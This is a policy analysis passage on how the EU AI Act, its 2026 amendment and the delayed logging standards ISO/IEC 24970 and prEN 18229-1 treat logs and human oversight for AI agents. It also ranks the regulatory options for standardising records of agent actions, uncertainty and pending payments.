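The AI Act requires logs and legally protects those who follow a standard, but its logging and oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk if it also judges people's creditworthiness, while an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk by its nature. The rules would therefore not cover the furniture maker's three purchasing agents, but they would cover a fourth agent that ranked applicants for a carpenter's job.

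The Act calls the supplier a "provider" and the furniture maker a "deployer". Four of its articles matter most here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People can understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system |
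| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |

According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, the logs required by Article 12 of the Act should help to identify risks and major changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

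Suppose the recruitment agent rejects 200 applicants. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to reverse those rejections. Article 12 requires a log, but doesn't list the fields that would explain a rejection, such as the criteria the agent used and who set them. If an applicant complains after seven months, both companies may already have deleted their logs, unless another law required them to keep them longer.

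The words "it controls" also matter because a supplier that runs the agent on its own computers may be the only company with the full log. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The supplier therefore has to explain its log format but doesn't have to use a common one.

The Act offers less support for the other two records. A provider must state the system's general level of accuracy but doesn't have to attach a probability to each action. No article requires a list of pending commitments. The best legal argument for such a list comes from Article 14, because an overseer can't reliably reverse an agent's decision without knowing what the decision set in motion and when the chance to cancel ends.

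A 2026 amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to explain their systems, give access to them and retain data. The office mainly supervises companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models. If a company refuses to supply information, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The threat of this penalty gives companies a strong reason to keep records, but not to keep them in a common format.

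### Why the Act has no agent session log

The AI Act applies to AI systems in general and does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues think this was deliberate, so that lawmakers would not have to update the definitions whenever the technology changed. As is usual in European product law, the Act sets goals and leaves the technical detail to standards. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

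The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For these, Article 12 lists four items: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. This shows that lawmakers can specify fields when they have a particular use in mind.

It can also mislead companies that want a definite list. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a set of unfinished company compliance notes, presents the same four items as minimum requirements for automatic logging in general. A recruitment agent doesn't search a database of faces, so a log built from that list would leave out most of what its overseer needs.

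By early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. The amendment adopted that summer uses the term "Agentic AI" in one of the codes that describe which systems a testing organisation is qualified to assess. That code covers "other emerging AI technologies" and does not define any records.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The recruitment log might show that a manager approved all 200 rejections, but not whether the manager opened any of the applications. The criticism is reasonable, although recording whether the manager opened them would also mean monitoring the manager more closely.

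### How a standard gains legal force

A European standard goes through several steps before it protects anyone:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC that sets out which legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act there are ten areas, including logging and human oversight.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
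4. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

The presumption of compliance applies from then on. According to the European Commission, an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, so a supplier can keep its own log format and show compliance another way.

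*Article 41* of the AI Act lets the European Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver on time, depart from its request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission can do so only if it has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to within a reasonable period, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft.

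Common specifications are stronger than a harmonised standard, because a supplier that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least as good. They would be the quickest way to write an agent's principal, authority and arguments into European rules for high-risk systems. But if the Commission later cited a harmonised standard on the same subject, it would have to repeal the specifications, so suppliers might need to change their logs twice.

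The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. MLex's undated article *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering using it at the time.

### What the two logging standards ask for

For Article 12, JTC 21 is relying on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that refers to it. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) says that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European draft connects it to the Act.

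The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main criterion for what to log. Events that trigger logging include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and interventions by people. According to VDE's summary, logs must record details of errors, how the system handled them, and context such as the time, the component and, where privacy permits, the user.

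The details of error handling include retries, which could help the overseer notice the duplicate timber order described earlier. VDE's list doesn't include the authority for an action or the last moment to cancel it.

ISO/IEC 24970 does not fix a file format. The draft mentions JSON and XML only as examples, and gives a screenshot as an example of a free-form log entry. Its information model, which describes the kinds of data in a log and how they relate, is in an "informative" annex, so suppliers may ignore it. Two suppliers could both follow the standard and produce logs that no single program can read.

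According to its introduction, the draft allows this flexibility because developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. That is a good argument against a fixed list of every event, but a weaker one against a short list of basic fields, because an overseer will always need to know who authorised an order.

Even so, one of its requirements could be very useful. A supplier's technical documentation must, where applicable, specify the log's data structures, justify the accuracy of the timestamps, and explain what happens if the log runs out of memory. A programmer or an AI model could use that specification to write an adapter. But the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, so the furniture maker should ask for this part in its contract.

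The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, adds rules tied to the Act. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the supplier must make sure logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The applicant who complained after seven months might still find a record. The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. This could include a delivery that never arrives, which is the closest either draft comes to covering pending commitments.

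But the European draft does not suit ordinary business agents well. It defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only if it could lead to one of these, so a mistaken €40,000 order would usually not count as harm. Most of its examples of events also concern machines, such as changes in a temperature reading or in processor use.

The draft standard also covers only part of the oversight problem. In January 2026 the working draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues. The version released for public comment in May covers only logging. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the July status of the AI Act standards, and none of those it lists is devoted to human oversight. Suppliers could therefore have a standard for keeping logs before they have one for designing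 agents that people can oversee.

Both texts have taken longer than planned:

| Date | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Project registered | |
| February 2025 | | Original date for the public enquiry |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Vote on the draft | |
| May 2026 | | Public enquiry begins, 15 months late |
| June 2026 | Reaches final draft | |
| August 2026 | | Consultation closes in Denmark |
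| Mid-2027 | Planned publication as a European standard, 14 June | Planned publication, 30 May |

The international logging standard was last recorded as a final draft, and the European one was at public enquiry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body, already lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026. CEN and CENELEC had hoped to finish the AI Act standards by the end of 2026, and decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts straight after a successful enquiry vote. The planned dates in 2027 suggest the European logging standard will miss that target.

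### How late standards moved the law

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Cooley, a law firm, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and education, a delay of 16 months
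- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, a delay of 12 months

Cooley calls late standards the main reason for the first delay. The amendment, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) adds that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Finishing the standards on time would therefore have removed an important reason for the postponement, but not the only one.

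The new timetable is still tight. If CEN and CENELEC publish the European logging standard on 30 May 2027, about six months will remain for the Commission to check and cite it and for suppliers to change their products. The new dates are fixed, so a further postponement would need another law.

The delay also sets an awkward precedent. If lawmakers move a deadline whenever a standard is late, a supplier that dislikes the standard has a reason to slow the committee down. The amendment contains no such accusation, and technical work on AI is difficult enough to explain a long delay. But by one count, companies and consultancies made up more than half of JTC 21's members, so the incentive deserves attention.

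The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes on a copy of the Act.) The amendment did remove the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Council of the EU text justifies this as giving providers more flexibility. Lawmakers thus dropped a required template they had already planned, which makes a required file format for agent logs look less likely in the near future.

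### Too early or too late

The argument for an early rule is that companies still have little to replace. Each year, customers build more dashboards, alerts and stored records around private formats, which raises the cost of changing. An early rule also gives an overseer better records sooner.

The argument for waiting is that the definitions are still changing, as the revisions to the Model Context Protocol and AP2 showed. A rule written before those revisions might have forced suppliers to keep using the old versions.

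Suppose a government can require an early format now or wait three years and require a better one. The early format is worth 5 a year to its users, and the better one is worth 10. Switching to the early format costs 8, and replacing it with the better one after three years costs another 12. If the government waits, switching costs 20 because private formats have become entrenched.

| Policy | Benefit over ten years | Cost | Result |
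|---|---|---|---|
| Early rule, never revised | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Early rule, revised after three years | 15 + 70 = 85 | 20 | 65 |
| First rule after three years | 70 | 20 | 50 |

An early rule is best if the government revises it in time and worst if it doesn't. With these numbers, acting early is the better bet if the chance of a timely revision is above 8/23, or about 35%. Past cases give some reason to doubt that a revision would be timely. US regulators took almost ten years to get common fields for swaps, and California's staff proposed a single protocol for car diagnostics 13 years after the original rule.

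Governments can get much of the benefit of acting early without choosing a file format. Software can convert records to a common format years later, but it can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as a spending limit. A rule could therefore first list the information suppliers must keep, and require a particular format only after several suppliers have tested it. The rule should also set a date for its first revision.

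The start date creates a further problem. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin need not comply until its design changes significantly. According to the Council of the EU text, selling a single unit before that date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A supplier could therefore hurry out a recruitment agent with a private log format in November 2027. The exemption might not last long, because suppliers often replace the model inside an agent, but they could argue that a new model is not a significant change of design. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

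### Privacy and competition law

A logging rule also has to fit with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A full log from the recruitment agent would contain 200 people's applications. The company could instead store each application separately, with its own deletion date, and put only a reference to it in the log. The overseer could still open the application on Wednesday, and the log would remain readable after the company deleted the personal data.

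A duty to hand over logs needs limits on who can request them and how they can be used. The AI Office may use the information it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft would let a third party see logs only if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. A duty to interoperate needs similar limits, because a connection that lets an overseer cancel an order could also let an intruder cancel it.

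Competition law limits what suppliers can agree among themselves. The Commission's guidelines generally accept a standard if anyone can help to write it, the process is transparent, nobody has to use it, and access is on fair terms. The six suppliers could still sign an agreement that takes effect only when all of them have joined, but they would need legal advice before making a binding promise to use the format. They would also be wise to let a seventh supplier take part, and to leave everyone free to offer other formats as well.

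Shared data is riskier than a shared format. To check whether an agent's stated confidence of 0.9 is accurate, a supplier may need to combine results from many customers. If those customers are competing furniture makers, the combined records could reveal what each pays for oak. The supplier could avoid this by sharing only the stated confidence, the type of purchase and whether the agent was right, because calibration does not require the price or the merchant's name.

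### Ranking the levers for each record

Convening is enough to standardise the action log fields that suppliers already need. For the principal, the authority and the full arguments, the best lever is a duty to keep specified information and document its structure, followed by legal protection for a standard that names the fields. Government purchasing is the next best choice, and the only one of these that would reach a timber agent without a new law. Regulators should wait for a tested standard before requiring a file format.

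In Europe, the quickest opportunity is the logging standard that JTC 21 is still revising. National standards bodies could ask the committee to move a few fields from the informative model into the requirements. This would help the recruitment agent's overseer, and suppliers might then use the same software for agents that are not high-risk.

**Uncertainty annotations** need government funding and purchasing support before legal requirements. Governments could pay for shared tests with known answers, then buy only from suppliers that publish their results. A law that only required a confidence field could repeat the failure of P3P, because suppliers could fill the field with meaningless numbers. Requiring suppliers to report outcomes would make this harder, but regulators would first have to agree with each industry on what counts as a correct result.

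**Pending commitments** justify the strongest lever, applied to the fewest fields, because two suppliers must both act before either benefits and a payment can't always be recovered. A financial regulator could require any agent that schedules a payment to store the order number and check the order's status immediately before paying. Merchants would have to report the status in a common format. If the furniture maker cancelled the timber order at 9:00, the invoice agent would find the cancellation at noon and not pay the €40,000.
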